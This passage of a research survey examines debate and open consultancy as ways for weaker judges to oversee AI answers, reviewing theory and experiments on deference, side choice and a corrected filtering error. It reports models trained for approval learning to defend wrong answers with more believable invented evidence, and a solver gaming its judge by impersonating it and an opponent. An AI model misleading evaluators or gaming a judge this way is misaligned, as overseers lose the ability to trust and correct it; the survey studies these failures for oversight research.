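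Roger also described a way to show the judge the choice without spoiling the incentive. Two debaters argue as usual, and the judge makes the final decision after also seeing the reasoning of a third AI, a consultant trained with open consultancy. Roger thought this would make decisions easier to understand but remove less of the judge's noise than taking the consultant's answer directly. He also expected the debaters to argue less truthfully about the consultant's reasoning than about the question itself.

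### Judges who fix their rule in advance

Roger's judge has to follow a rule even when breaking it would give a more accurate verdict. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender can commit to a rule in this way. Other economists have studied models in which the listener can commit, and asked whether the listener needs to.

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), a speaker wants a listener to accept a request, and the listener decides in advance which evidence will persuade them. In one example, the speaker has done two tasks, each with a score equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants to accept if the average is at least 0.5, but the speaker can prove only one score. If the listener accepts any score above 0.5, they make the wrong decision 25% of the time. The best rule is to accept only scores above 2/3, which reduces the error rate to 17%.

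A listener who had made no commitment would arrive at the same rule. The speaker shows the better score, so if it is t, the other score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to t. The chance that the average is at least 0.5 is then (2t − 1)/t, which is above one half only when t is above 2/3. Glazer and Rubinstein proved more generally that every optimal rule is credible if there are finitely many possible cases and the listener can only accept or reject. A rule is credible if in some equilibrium the listener wants to follow it after hearing the speaker.

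That equilibrium can be fragile. In another of their examples, a television producer wants a guest with strong views. Of the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% have no views and 30% are pretenders who can pose as either. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who states a view. If the pretenders split evenly, a candidate who sounds like a dove has a 0.2/0.35 = 57% chance of being one, and the producer is happy to keep to the rule. If they all pose as doves, the chance falls to 40%, and the producer would rather break it. The pretenders have no reason to prefer either pose, just as a consultant facing a deferential judge has no reason to prefer the right answer.

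When the listener has a third option, they may need to commit in advance to how they will respond. Suppose state 1 has a probability of 40% and state 2 has 60%, and the speaker can prove state 2 but not state 1. The listener gains 1 for an action that matches the state, loses 1 for one that doesn't, and gets 0 for playing safe. The speaker always likes action 1 best and the safe option least. The listener's best strategy is to promise action 2 if they see the proof and the safe option if they don't, because the speaker will then show the proof. But when no proof appears, the listener knows that the state is 1 and wants to take action 1. A speaker who expects the listener to do so will hide the proof. A judge who can refer a question to an expert also has a third option, and might have to keep using it even when the speaker's silence seems to reveal the answer.

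In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) found natural conditions under which a listener who picks a number instead of a verdict gains nothing from commitment. The speaker always wants a higher number and can withhold evidence but not fake it. The listener wants the number to be as close as possible to the right one. The result also requires that telling the whole truth have a slight inherent advantage, so that the speaker does it whenever nothing else is at stake.

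Hart and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who sets a professor's salary. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays 90 for good evidence and 50 for silence. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to promise to pay at least as much for it as for silence. That would mean paying the least valuable professors as much as those worth 60, so the promise isn't worth making.

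The result for numbers only partly applies to verdicts. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, showed that when the listener has only a few possible actions, there may be no equilibrium of the kind Hart and colleagues describe. If a regulator will reject an aircraft design anyway, the manufacturer loses nothing by revealing bad test results. But if manufacturers always revealed bad results, the regulator would approve any design submitted without them, and manufacturers would start hiding them again. Jiang solves this by making the speaker slightly unsure how much evidence the listener requires, so that stronger evidence always improves the speaker's chances.

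A judge trained or instructed in advance is a committed listener. If the consultant's side is assigned and its evidence can be checked, the 2006 result fits a judge who accepts or rejects the answer, and the 2017 result fits one who reports a probability. In both cases, the judge could follow the best rule even without commitment. Neither theorem covers a consultant that freely chooses its side, because it then decides which request to make, and announcing that choice is cheap talk.

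Hart and colleagues use their result to argue that courts should be allowed to hold silence against a defendant. Treating silence as bad news gives the speaker a reason to disclose. Roger's rule instead forbids the judge from treating the consultant's choice as good news, because that inference would remove the consultant's reason to choose well.

In open consultancy, it therefore helps the judge to commit to a rule. Suppose the judge promises to follow the consultant on 90% of questions, picked at random, and to rely on their own reading for the other 10%. The judge's accuracy is then 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 65% = 82%, and the consultant wins 96.5% of the time when arguing for right answers and 93.5% when arguing for wrong ones. This 3-point difference outweighs a small preference on the consultant's part for wrong verdicts. But on each question in the 10%, the judge would be more accurate if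 they broke the promise and followed the consultant.

Random checks play a similar part in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004). Suppose a speaker claims that at least two of three facts are in their favour, when each fact has an even chance of being so, and the listener can check only one. If the listener asks which two and checks one of those at random, they make the wrong decision 19% of the time, compared with 25% under the best rule without randomness. When there are only two facts, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that there is an optimal rule the listener is willing to carry out afterwards. In the consultancy example, the judge would not be willing to carry out the rule, because their own reading is less reliable than the choice it would replace.

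Roger's scheme does all the judging during training, so it doesn't reduce accuracy for users. It depends on the consultant choosing the same way when nobody is scoring it. A trained model with fixed weights can follow the scoring rule automatically, but a person told to ignore the choice may still consider it.

### How far people defer

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) tested how people judge a model they know is usually right. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each of a question's two possible answers, then saw the answer and explanation from GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question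 online without AI, and gave their final probabilities. Half also got research guidelines written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the guidelines were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, which is not a significant difference. Someone who accepted every answer without research would have done about as well.

Participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, raising their odds on GPT-4's answer by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. But even when it was wrong, they were on average more confident in it after their research than before. If people read evidence correctly, more evidence should lower the average log odds they give to wrong answers. The rise is therefore a sign of bias, although GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and the sources on those may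 have been unusually misleading.

When they found nothing that contradicted GPT-4, many participants took that as support for it. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The guidelines were of limited use, since experts thought only 39% of the guidelines' suggestions on these 12 questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

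In the extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues describe in more detail an earlier experiment with 192 people. Each answered four questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants got 55% right before the chat and 69% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and got 73% right.

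Participants who read both arguments deferred less to the model. On average, they raised the odds on its answer by a factor of about 3, compared with about 5 in the other group, and they were more often right when the model was wrong. A choice that is right 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3, so on average they moved about as far as the choice alone would justify. Under Roger's rule, the choice should not have moved them at all. Their stated probabilities were less accurate overall than the other group's.

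In 72 conversations, participants ended with the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the chat.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, accuracy was lower in longer conversations and highest among people who didn't talk to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. Someone who knows 30% of the answers, using a model that is right on 75% of the rest, would get 82.5% right this way without assessing the model's arguments. The advantage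 disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

### How random assignment hides deference

These studies used open consultancy in the loose sense, since the model gave its own answer but nobody trained it to be convincing. Recchia and colleagues chose this design because assigned consultancy can't show whether knowing that a model is usually right makes people less careful.

The example at the start of this section shows how much the two designs differ:

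| Judge | Accuracy, assigned side | Accuracy, chosen side | Extra win rate for right answers, chosen side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the consultant's answer | 50% | 84% | 0 points |
| Uses only their own reading | 65% | 65% | 30 points |
| Correct Bayesian | 65% | 84% | 0 points |

In assigned consultancy, a coin picks the consultant's side, so a judge who knows this has no reason to defer to the choice. Assigned consultancy therefore can't show whether the same judge would still rely on their own reading of the arguments when the consultant chooses the side and is usually right. In open consultancy, where the consultant does choose, accuracy doesn't distinguish a judge who weighs everything correctly from one who never reads the arguments. A judge who relies on their own reading scores lowest, even though that judge provides the best training signal.

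The judge's knowledge of the procedure also matters. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues can't show how judges respond when they know the AI chose its side, because the judges in those experiments didn't know of any such choice.

Hiding the model's choice may not stop judges from deferring to it. Recchia and colleagues warn of "implicit consultancy", in which judges guess what the model would say and lean towards that answer before anyone argues. For example, every judge can guess how an AI system would answer if asked whether it is aligned with human aims.

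Researchers could measure this effect by showing two groups of judges the same transcript, telling one group that a coin flip picked the side and the other that the AI did. The difference between the odds the two groups report is the weight judges give to the choice. Roger's scoring rule would work as intended only if both groups reported the same odds when asked to ignore the choice.

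## Experiments with assigned and chosen sides

Most experiments on debate and consultancy assign the sides, while several proposals for training let the AI choose. Accuracy figures from the two designs aren't directly comparable, because a judge can be much more accurate in one than in the other while reading the arguments the same way.

### One judge, two scores

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant defends the right answer and 30% of the time when it defends the wrong one. In assigned consultancy, the two cases are equally common, so the judge's accuracy is 60%. In open consultancy, if the consultant chooses the right answer 84% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 30%, or about 80%. Accuracy rises because the consultant defends the wrong answer less often, even though the judge is no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

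In general, let R be the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer, W the judge's accuracy when it defends the wrong one, and q the share of questions on which a free consultant chooses correctly. Then:

assigned accuracy = (R + W)/2

open accuracy = qR + (1 − q)W

open accuracy − assigned accuracy = (q − ½)(R − W)

The difference is largest for judges who accept most of what they hear, because their R is high and their W is low. The table compares three cases, with q at 84%.

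| Judge | Accuracy, right consultant | Accuracy, wrong consultant | Assigned accuracy | Open accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts most answers | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Equally accurate with both | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Accepts most answers, from a more persuasive consultant | 95% | 15% | 55% | 82% |

The credulous judge scores 12 points lower than the careful judge when the experimenter assigns the sides and 8 points higher when the consultant chooses. A more persuasive consultant lowers the credulous judge's accuracy when sides are assigned and raises it when the consultant chooses.

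If a judge reads arguments the same way in both designs, assigned accuracy also measures how strongly, on average, the judge's verdicts would reward a consultant for choosing the right side. Consultants win more often when they argue for the right answer, and the difference in win rate is twice the assigned accuracy minus 1, or 20 percentage points for the credulous judge and 44 for the careful one. Open accuracy measures how often the verdicts are right when consultants choose their own side.

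### People judging assigned sides

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to act as debaters, consultants and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round of debate revealed at most about 1.8% of a story. Judges could rarely guess the answer beforehand, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They learned the right answer after each session, so they could improve.

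Timing can reveal who is lying even when the sides are assigned at random. Debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so the researchers waited until both speeches were ready before showing either to the judge.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. By the formula above, the right answer's win rate was 68 points higher than the wrong answer's in debate and 48 points higher in consultancy. A consultant free to choose its side could have closed the 10-point gap in accuracy without changing how anyone judged. If it chose correctly 84% of the time, judges would have needed to be about 29 points more accurate with right consultants than with wrong ones, since 0.34 × 29 is about 10.

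The causes of the mistakes suggest that the gap in incentives would be harder to close. In 52% of the errors in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the errors in debate, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Michael and colleagues expected that more skilled speakers would cause more errors by obscuring evidence and fewer by missing arguments or evidence. With GPT-4 as debater and consultant, they found no difference between the two protocols, possibly because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving or arguing.

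In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues then tested language models of different strengths on the same collection of questions. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy in consultancy fell, as in the last row of the table above. The human judges' most common mistake in consultancy, by far, was failing to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Agreeing with a wrong consultant that had no plausible evidence was about a fifth as common.

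Khan's team drew the consultant's side separately for each session, so some judges met more right consultants than others. To correct for this, they calculated each judge's accuracy with right and wrong consultants separately and averaged the two. Without this correction, the credulous judge who met 12 right consultants and 8 wrong ones would have scored 66% instead of 60%.

Debate may also beat consultancy partly because the judge hears both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a baseline called double consultancy to separate this effect from any benefit of the debaters answering each other. In double consultancy, the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer before giving a single verdict.

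### Human and model judges in 2026

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues had 507 human participants and used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. They covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, with ten specific questions on each. Every participant judged a single question, before and after reading the arguments. The researchers assigned all the sides and didn't tell the debaters what the judge believed, so the AI couldn't choose its side or pander to the judge's opinion.

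Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it near 50%. These figures are weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than they seem, partly because the debate group started about ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages are also consistent with groups of 92 and 80 judges, which are too small to show that final accuracy was higher after debate (57.6%) than after consultancy (48.75%). However, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which also assigned the sides, found significantly higher final accuracy after debate (70.1%) than after consultancy (60.0%).

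After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked another group a related question instead of the one they had read about. These participants scored 58.4%, almost the same as people tested on the original question, though not significantly above chance. Judges were also right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-deliberation conditions, 61.3% of all verdicts after debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

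Model judges mostly didn't benefit. The table shows results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

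The larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little. That doesn't explain the fall in accuracy for Gemma, the small open model, whose verdicts after the debate were no better than chance.

Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a true or false general belief about the subject in their instructions, to imitate people who start out informed or misinformed. With a true belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy. With a false one, it rose from 11% to 21%. The consultant evidently persuaded this judge toward both right and wrong answers, as we would expect from a speaker who defends the wrong answer half the time. Debate instead reinforced the judge's starting belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Some other models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy, with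 the two beliefs equally common, rose from 50% to 60% after debate.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the main comparison of assigned and chosen sides in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and had models produce about five million responses. In the three extractive tasks, the debaters could read and quote an article that the judge couldn't see. The five closed tasks had no hidden article and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The one multimodal task had questions that combined text and images.

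In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and consultant. The weakest judge was Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equal in the middle, and the strongest was Gemini Pro 1.5. Only Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images. Each session lasted three rounds. For every question, the consultant defended the right answer in one session and the wrong answer in another.

One consultancy shows how a judge can catch a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The question was when an AI first beat a professional at Go, and the consultant had to defend 1996. The judge asked for the name of the program and the player it had beaten, and the consultant retreated to a vaguer claim about a program from the 1990s. When asked again, the consultant said that detailed records from the period were hard to find, and the judge rejected the answer.

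With assigned sides, debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy overall on every type of task. Its advantage over no help at all was less consistent:

- On extractive questions, every judge except Gemma 7B did better after a debate than when answering without the article. All of them did best when they could simply read the article themselves.
- On closed questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone, and so did Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself.
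- On multimodal questions, consultancy was significantly worse than the other methods, while debate was about as good as no help.

Cutting the sessions from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did having the debaters submit the best of four drafts. Asking the judge to reason step by step often made its verdicts worse. Kenton and colleagues suspected that a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

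They also looked at 24 mistakes by the strongest judge. Twelve were on a logic task, and the judge's own faulty logic caused 11 of them, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. A judge who can't follow such an argument might do better to trust a debater that is usually right. But when the experimenter assigns the sides, the judge can't use them to tell which debater that is.

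In a separate test, four models gave opening arguments as debaters, and all were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, especially on closed questions. This fits Roger's convincingness condition, at least for debate. The advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's skill, though it may have on extractive questions. The debaters had been trained with RLHF that rewards honesty, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods than a model trained only to win.

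### Results for chosen sides

Kenton and colleagues treated Gemini Pro 1.5's direct answers as its choices of side. These answers were right on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal questions, which include images. If the model was equally reliable whichever answer was right, its choices had likelihood ratios of 7.3, 5.25 and 2.4. A judge who trusted the consultant equally on all three types would therefore trust it too much on multimodal questions.

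In open consultancy, judges were usually right when the consultant had the right answer and usually wrong when it didn't. In open debate, where the protagonist defends its own answer against an opponent, judges did slightly worse when the protagonist was right and much better when it was wrong. They accepted the consultant's answer at least as often as the protagonist's on every task type.

Whether debate or consultancy gives more accurate verdicts depends on how often the AI chooses the correct side. At 84%, correct choices are 5.25 times as common as wrong ones, so debate is more accurate overall only if adding an opponent raises the judge's accuracy on wrong choices by more than 5.25 points for every point it lowers accuracy on correct ones. At 71%, the threshold is about 2.4 points. The next table illustrates this with invented judges. In consultancy, they reach the correct verdict in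 90% of cases where the AI chose correctly and 30% of cases where it chose wrongly. In debate, the figures are 80% and 65%.

| Questions | AI chooses correctly | Accuracy in open consultancy | Accuracy in open debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 88% | 83% | 78% |
| Closed | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| Multimodal | 71% | 73% | 76% |

The real results were similar. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate on extractive questions. On the other two types of question, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats, while weaker judges were more accurate in consultancy.

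Kenton and colleagues thought noticing when the stronger model is wrong probably matters most for training. With the invented rates, a wrong choice wins 70% of the time in consultancy and 35% in debate. Training on the consultancy verdicts would therefore reinforce many more wrong answers, even on the closed questions where those verdicts are more accurate overall.

When Kenton and colleagues posted their results online, Roger commented that he wasn't surprised judges did badly when the consultant believed the wrong answer. He saw open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and didn't expect it to catch the model's mistakes. He was more interested in whether a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible would still argue for what it believed.

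### Selected cases instead of free choices

Kenton and colleagues picked the open sessions out of the assigned ones afterwards, so no consultant or debater chose a side. They told the consultant in its instructions which answer to defend and that winning was more important than absolute honesty. They told the judge only that the consultant would argue "for the correct or incorrect answer".

These judges therefore had no reason to treat the side as evidence. The assigned and open scores differ because the researchers counted different sessions. The assigned score includes both consultancies for each question, while the open score includes only the one in which the consultant defended its own answer. On most questions, the discarded session was the one in which it defended a wrong answer. The judge's verdicts in the remaining sessions did not change.

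Every debate contains both answers, so all the debates stay in the data, and the researchers only had to label one debater in each as the protagonist. Open debate therefore has the same accuracy as assigned debate, apart from a few cases where the judge gave no valid answer, so only consultancy could gain from this reanalysis.

The reanalysis also changes which questions are counted. Judges did about equally well in the assigned and open sessions when consultants defended the right answer, but did worse in the open sessions when consultants defended the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues say this is probably because the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average, whereas an assigned consultant also defends the wrong answer on easy questions.

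To see how much this can matter, suppose the first invented judge still accepts 90% of right answers on every question and rejects 30% of wrong ones overall. But the judge rejects 34% of wrong answers on the 84% of questions that the consultant can answer, and only 9% on the rest. Assigned accuracy is still 60%, but open accuracy is now 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 9% = 77%, three points lower than the simple formula predicts.

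The effect on the consultant's incentive is more serious. On the easier questions, defending the right answer adds 24 percentage points to the consultant's win rate. On the harder ones it subtracts one point, because the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones. So although the average gain is 20 points, the judge gives no useful signal on the questions where the consultant needs correcting.

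The real judges may have been in this position. Kenton and colleagues report that in open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges equally whether its answer was right or wrong. But this result compares right choices on one set of questions with wrong choices on another. To measure the incentive, we need the judge's response to both answers on the same question. Since the researchers ran both consultancies for every question, they could measure this directly from their data.

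Question difficulty may not be the whole explanation. In open sessions, the consultant always defends what it believes, but when assigned a wrong answer it usually argues against its belief. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models win more often when they argue for what they believe, so some consultants that chose a wrong answer may have been more convincing because they believed it. Comparing open and assigned sessions on questions where the judge alone was equally accurate would help separate the two explanations. Neither explanation depends on the judge responding to the consultant's choice of side.

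A judge who did respond might defer to the consultant. If the first invented judge always did so, accuracy would rise from 80% to 84%, but the consultant's incentive to choose correctly would fall from 20 points to zero.

### The filtering error

The first version of the results contained a mistake. Roger noticed that, on closed questions, judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as when they answered alone. That was odd, because the weaker judges could have scored higher by accepting the consultant's answer. He suggested that the judges were suspicious of the consultant, which would be reasonable if they didn't know it was honest.

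Kenton and colleagues checked their code and found a different cause. The code had selected sessions using the judge model's direct answer instead of the consultant's. So in the supposedly open consultancies, the consultant defended the answer the judge would have given without help. The same mistake affected the choice of protagonist in open debate.

| | Original results | Corrected results |
|---|---|---|
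| Model whose direct answer set the side | Judge | Consultant or debater |
| Accuracy of weaker judges in open consultancy, closed questions | About the same as the judge alone | About the same as the consultant alone |
| Open consultancy compared with open debate, weaker judges | About equal | Consultancy more accurate |
| Accuracy of open debate | Same as assigned debate | Same as assigned debate |

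The protagonist's win rate also rose slightly after the correction.

The faulty filter had accidentally simulated a consultant that panders perfectly by always defending the judge's answer. If a judge alone is right on 65% of questions, a judge who accepts this consultant's answer is still right on 65%. The original results on closed questions match this prediction. Both analyses used sessions from the same consultant model and verdicts from the same judges. The verdicts were as accurate as the judge alone when the sides were selected by the judge's opinion, and roughly as accurate as the consultant when they were selected by the consultant's opinion.

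The corrected figures also suggest that the weaker judges rarely overruled the consultant, and so behaved much like judges who defer, even though they had been told nothing about its reliability. If a judge accepts right and wrong choices at the same rate w, accuracy on the closed questions is 0.84w + 0.16(1 − w). This is 70% at an acceptance rate of 80%, and it gets close to the consultant's 84% only when the judge accepts nearly every choice.

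The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, keeps the corrected results. The preprint had described accuracy in open consultancy and open debate as roughly equal on closed and multimodal questions. The conference version reports this only for the strongest judge and adds that weaker judges were less accurate in debate. It still uses sessions selected afterwards, although its abstract says the researchers let the models choose which answer to argue for.

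In their reply to Roger, the researchers said they hadn't tried a fully open debate, in which both debaters choose and may pick the same side. They thought this would probably be a better comparison with open consultancy and hoped to test it in their next project.

### Telling the judge who chose

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to the experiment suggested earlier, in which two groups of judges read the same transcript but are told different things about who chose the side. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, every proposer defended its own solution, so there were no sessions with assigned sides to compare. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* had consultants choose a position and then repeated the sessions with the stances switched, but its questions had no right answers to check the verdicts against.

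The closest experiment is the first by Recchia and colleagues, in which people questioned GPT-3.5. Participants knew that the model was usually right. After the conversation, they raised their odds on the model's direct answer by a factor of about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. If they had relied only on the model's reputation, the two factors should have been the same, so the conversations must have given them further evidence. But the increase for wrong answers could have come from trust in the model, from its arguments or from both. Comparison with a group that knew the answers had been assigned at random would have helped separate these explanations.

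The sessions that Kenton and colleagues selected would allow such a test without deceiving anyone. In each session, the experimenters assigned the side, and the model gave the same answer when asked directly. Researchers could truthfully tell one group of judges only that the side was assigned, and tell a second group both facts and the model's accuracy on similar questions. For closed questions, a judge who applies Bayes' rule correctly should report odds for the model's answer that are 5.25 times as high in the second group as in the first.

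A third group of judges could see the discarded sessions and learn that the model was defending an answer it had rejected when asked directly. These judges should divide their odds by 5.25. Their task would be a harder test of whether people can use information about the model's choice, because the information would contradict the argument in front of them.

The experiment wouldn't need to be large. Recchia and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that individual changes in log odds had a standard deviation of about 1.6. A factor of 5.25 is a change of 1.66 in log odds, so about 15 judgments per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a full Bayesian response at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting half the full response would take about 60 judgments per group, and detecting a tenth of it would take about 1,500. The experiment would need somewhat more judgments if each person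 judged several transcripts, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

If both groups of judges read identical transcripts, the difference between the groups would isolate the effect of knowing about the choice. A consultant that really chooses its answer may also argue differently from one that is assigned it. To measure that separately, researchers would need to generate new sessions in which the consultant picks its side, and tell only half the judges that it did. Within each half, they could compare these sessions with assigned ones that defend the same answer to the same question.

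## What training to win does to the choice

The theory describes advisers that have adapted to the reward they get for each verdict. Most models in the last section were only instructed to win, so their behaviour may mainly reflect habits from earlier training. The experiment Roger most wanted to see would test whether a consultant that is trained to convince the judge, and can choose its side, learns to defend what it thinks is true or whatever is easiest to argue for.

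He also suggested a harder version, in which the consultant earns a small bonus for bad answers. If it still defended right answers, its honesty would come from the reward for convincing the judge. Without the bonus, its honesty could be luck, because an honest and a misleading consultant can have the same win rate, as the Bayesian persuasion model showed. No experiment appears to have run either version in full, but several have trained models to win a judge's approval and counted how often their answers were right.

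### Approval training as open consultancy

In an appendix to *Open consultancy*, Roger points out that ordinary RLHF is already close to his proposal. The model picks an answer and gives its reasons, and a reward model trained to predict human ratings scores the response. Where an answer needs justifying, high scores will mostly go to responses that are convincing to the reward model. Nobody assigns the model a side, and users later take its answer without any judging.

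Roger lists two differences. The reward model usually scores other things besides convincingness, and it may have memorised the true answers to similar questions, which can't happen with questions that people can't answer. Unlike ordinary RLHF, his scheme also requires the judge to score each argument as if a coin flip had picked the side.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the closest experiment to trained open consultancy in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave a small model, Llama 2 7B, two-choice questions about long passages, and it had to pick an answer and argue for it. They trained it with two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments from Khan's debate experiments, and the other imitated users' preferences between chatbot replies. Then 35 paid evaluators, who could read the passage but had only three minutes per question, judged the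 model's answers from before and after training.

| Reward model | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Preferences between replies | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the model's choices, but it made the model better at defending wrong answers. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it made up was more believable.

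The error rates also give a rough idea of the model's incentive to choose the right answer. If half its choices were right both before and after training, then with the first reward model, evaluators approved right answers 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training and 17 points less often afterwards. With the second, the advantage of right answers shrank from 18 points to 4. These differences overstate the problem if the model's wrong choices were on harder questions, and the evaluators' verdicts were not the training reward. But the differences suggest that a consultant can reduce the advantage of choosing the right answer by getting better at arguing.

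When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true answers instead, its accuracy improved, so it could have chosen better, but rewarding it for approval hadn't taught it to. This gives little support to Roger's prediction that trained open consultancy would do well on the same set of questions, although a larger model might have known the right answer more often.

### A solver with only a judge to convince

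The baseline in the 2026 debate training by Kenton and colleagues is also a form of open consultancy. A solver, a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The solver started slightly below that but soon exceeded it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

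At first the solver's accuracy rose with its reward, peaking at 72.6% on problems outside the training set. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text in which the solver impersonated the judge or an opponent. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The solver overlooked that the secretary might already have typed the last letter, but the judge accepted its answer after the solver wrote that an imaginary opponent could find no flaws and repeated that the answer was easy to follow. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

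Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth. Let r and w be the judge's approval rates for right and wrong solutions, q the share of solutions that are right, and P the share that the judge approves. Then:

MCC = (r − w) × √(q(1 − q) / (P(1 − P)))

The first factor is the extra reward for being right, so a falling MCC usually means the solver's incentive to find the right answer is disappearing. Suppose that early in training 70% of solutions are right, and the judge approves 95% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.815 and the MCC is 0.53. If the solver then learns tricks that raise the two approval rates to 99% and 95% while its accuracy drops to 65%, the average reward rises to 0.976 and the MCC falls to 0.12. A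 right solution now earns only 0.04 more than a wrong one on average, compared with 0.45 before.

Roger's convincingness condition therefore fits early training, when right answers were easier to make convincing and the solver produced more of them. Later training looks more like training against a judge who defers. The condition can hold at first and later fail with the same judge, because training changes how convincing the solver can make a wrong answer.

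### What a critic changes

In the debate version, a copy of the same model read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge voted. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%. Training directly on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that figure. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

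With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's MCC held up for much longer, which matters more than the modest gain at the peak. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training the baseline at its best point. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

A good critique gave the judge something specific to check. In one problem, the solver had to minimise an expression and assumed that a boundary value was attainable. The critic pointed out that at this value the cubic equation had only one real root, while the problem required three positive ones. The judge then rejected the solution.

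In a preliminary run, Kenton and colleagues had the judge pick the better of two separate attempts, and the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. This favours Khan's side of his dispute with Roger, since the judge saw two solutions but no exchange between the speakers. However, the test isn't clean, because two separate attempts can reach the same wrong answer.

### What happens to the critic's stance

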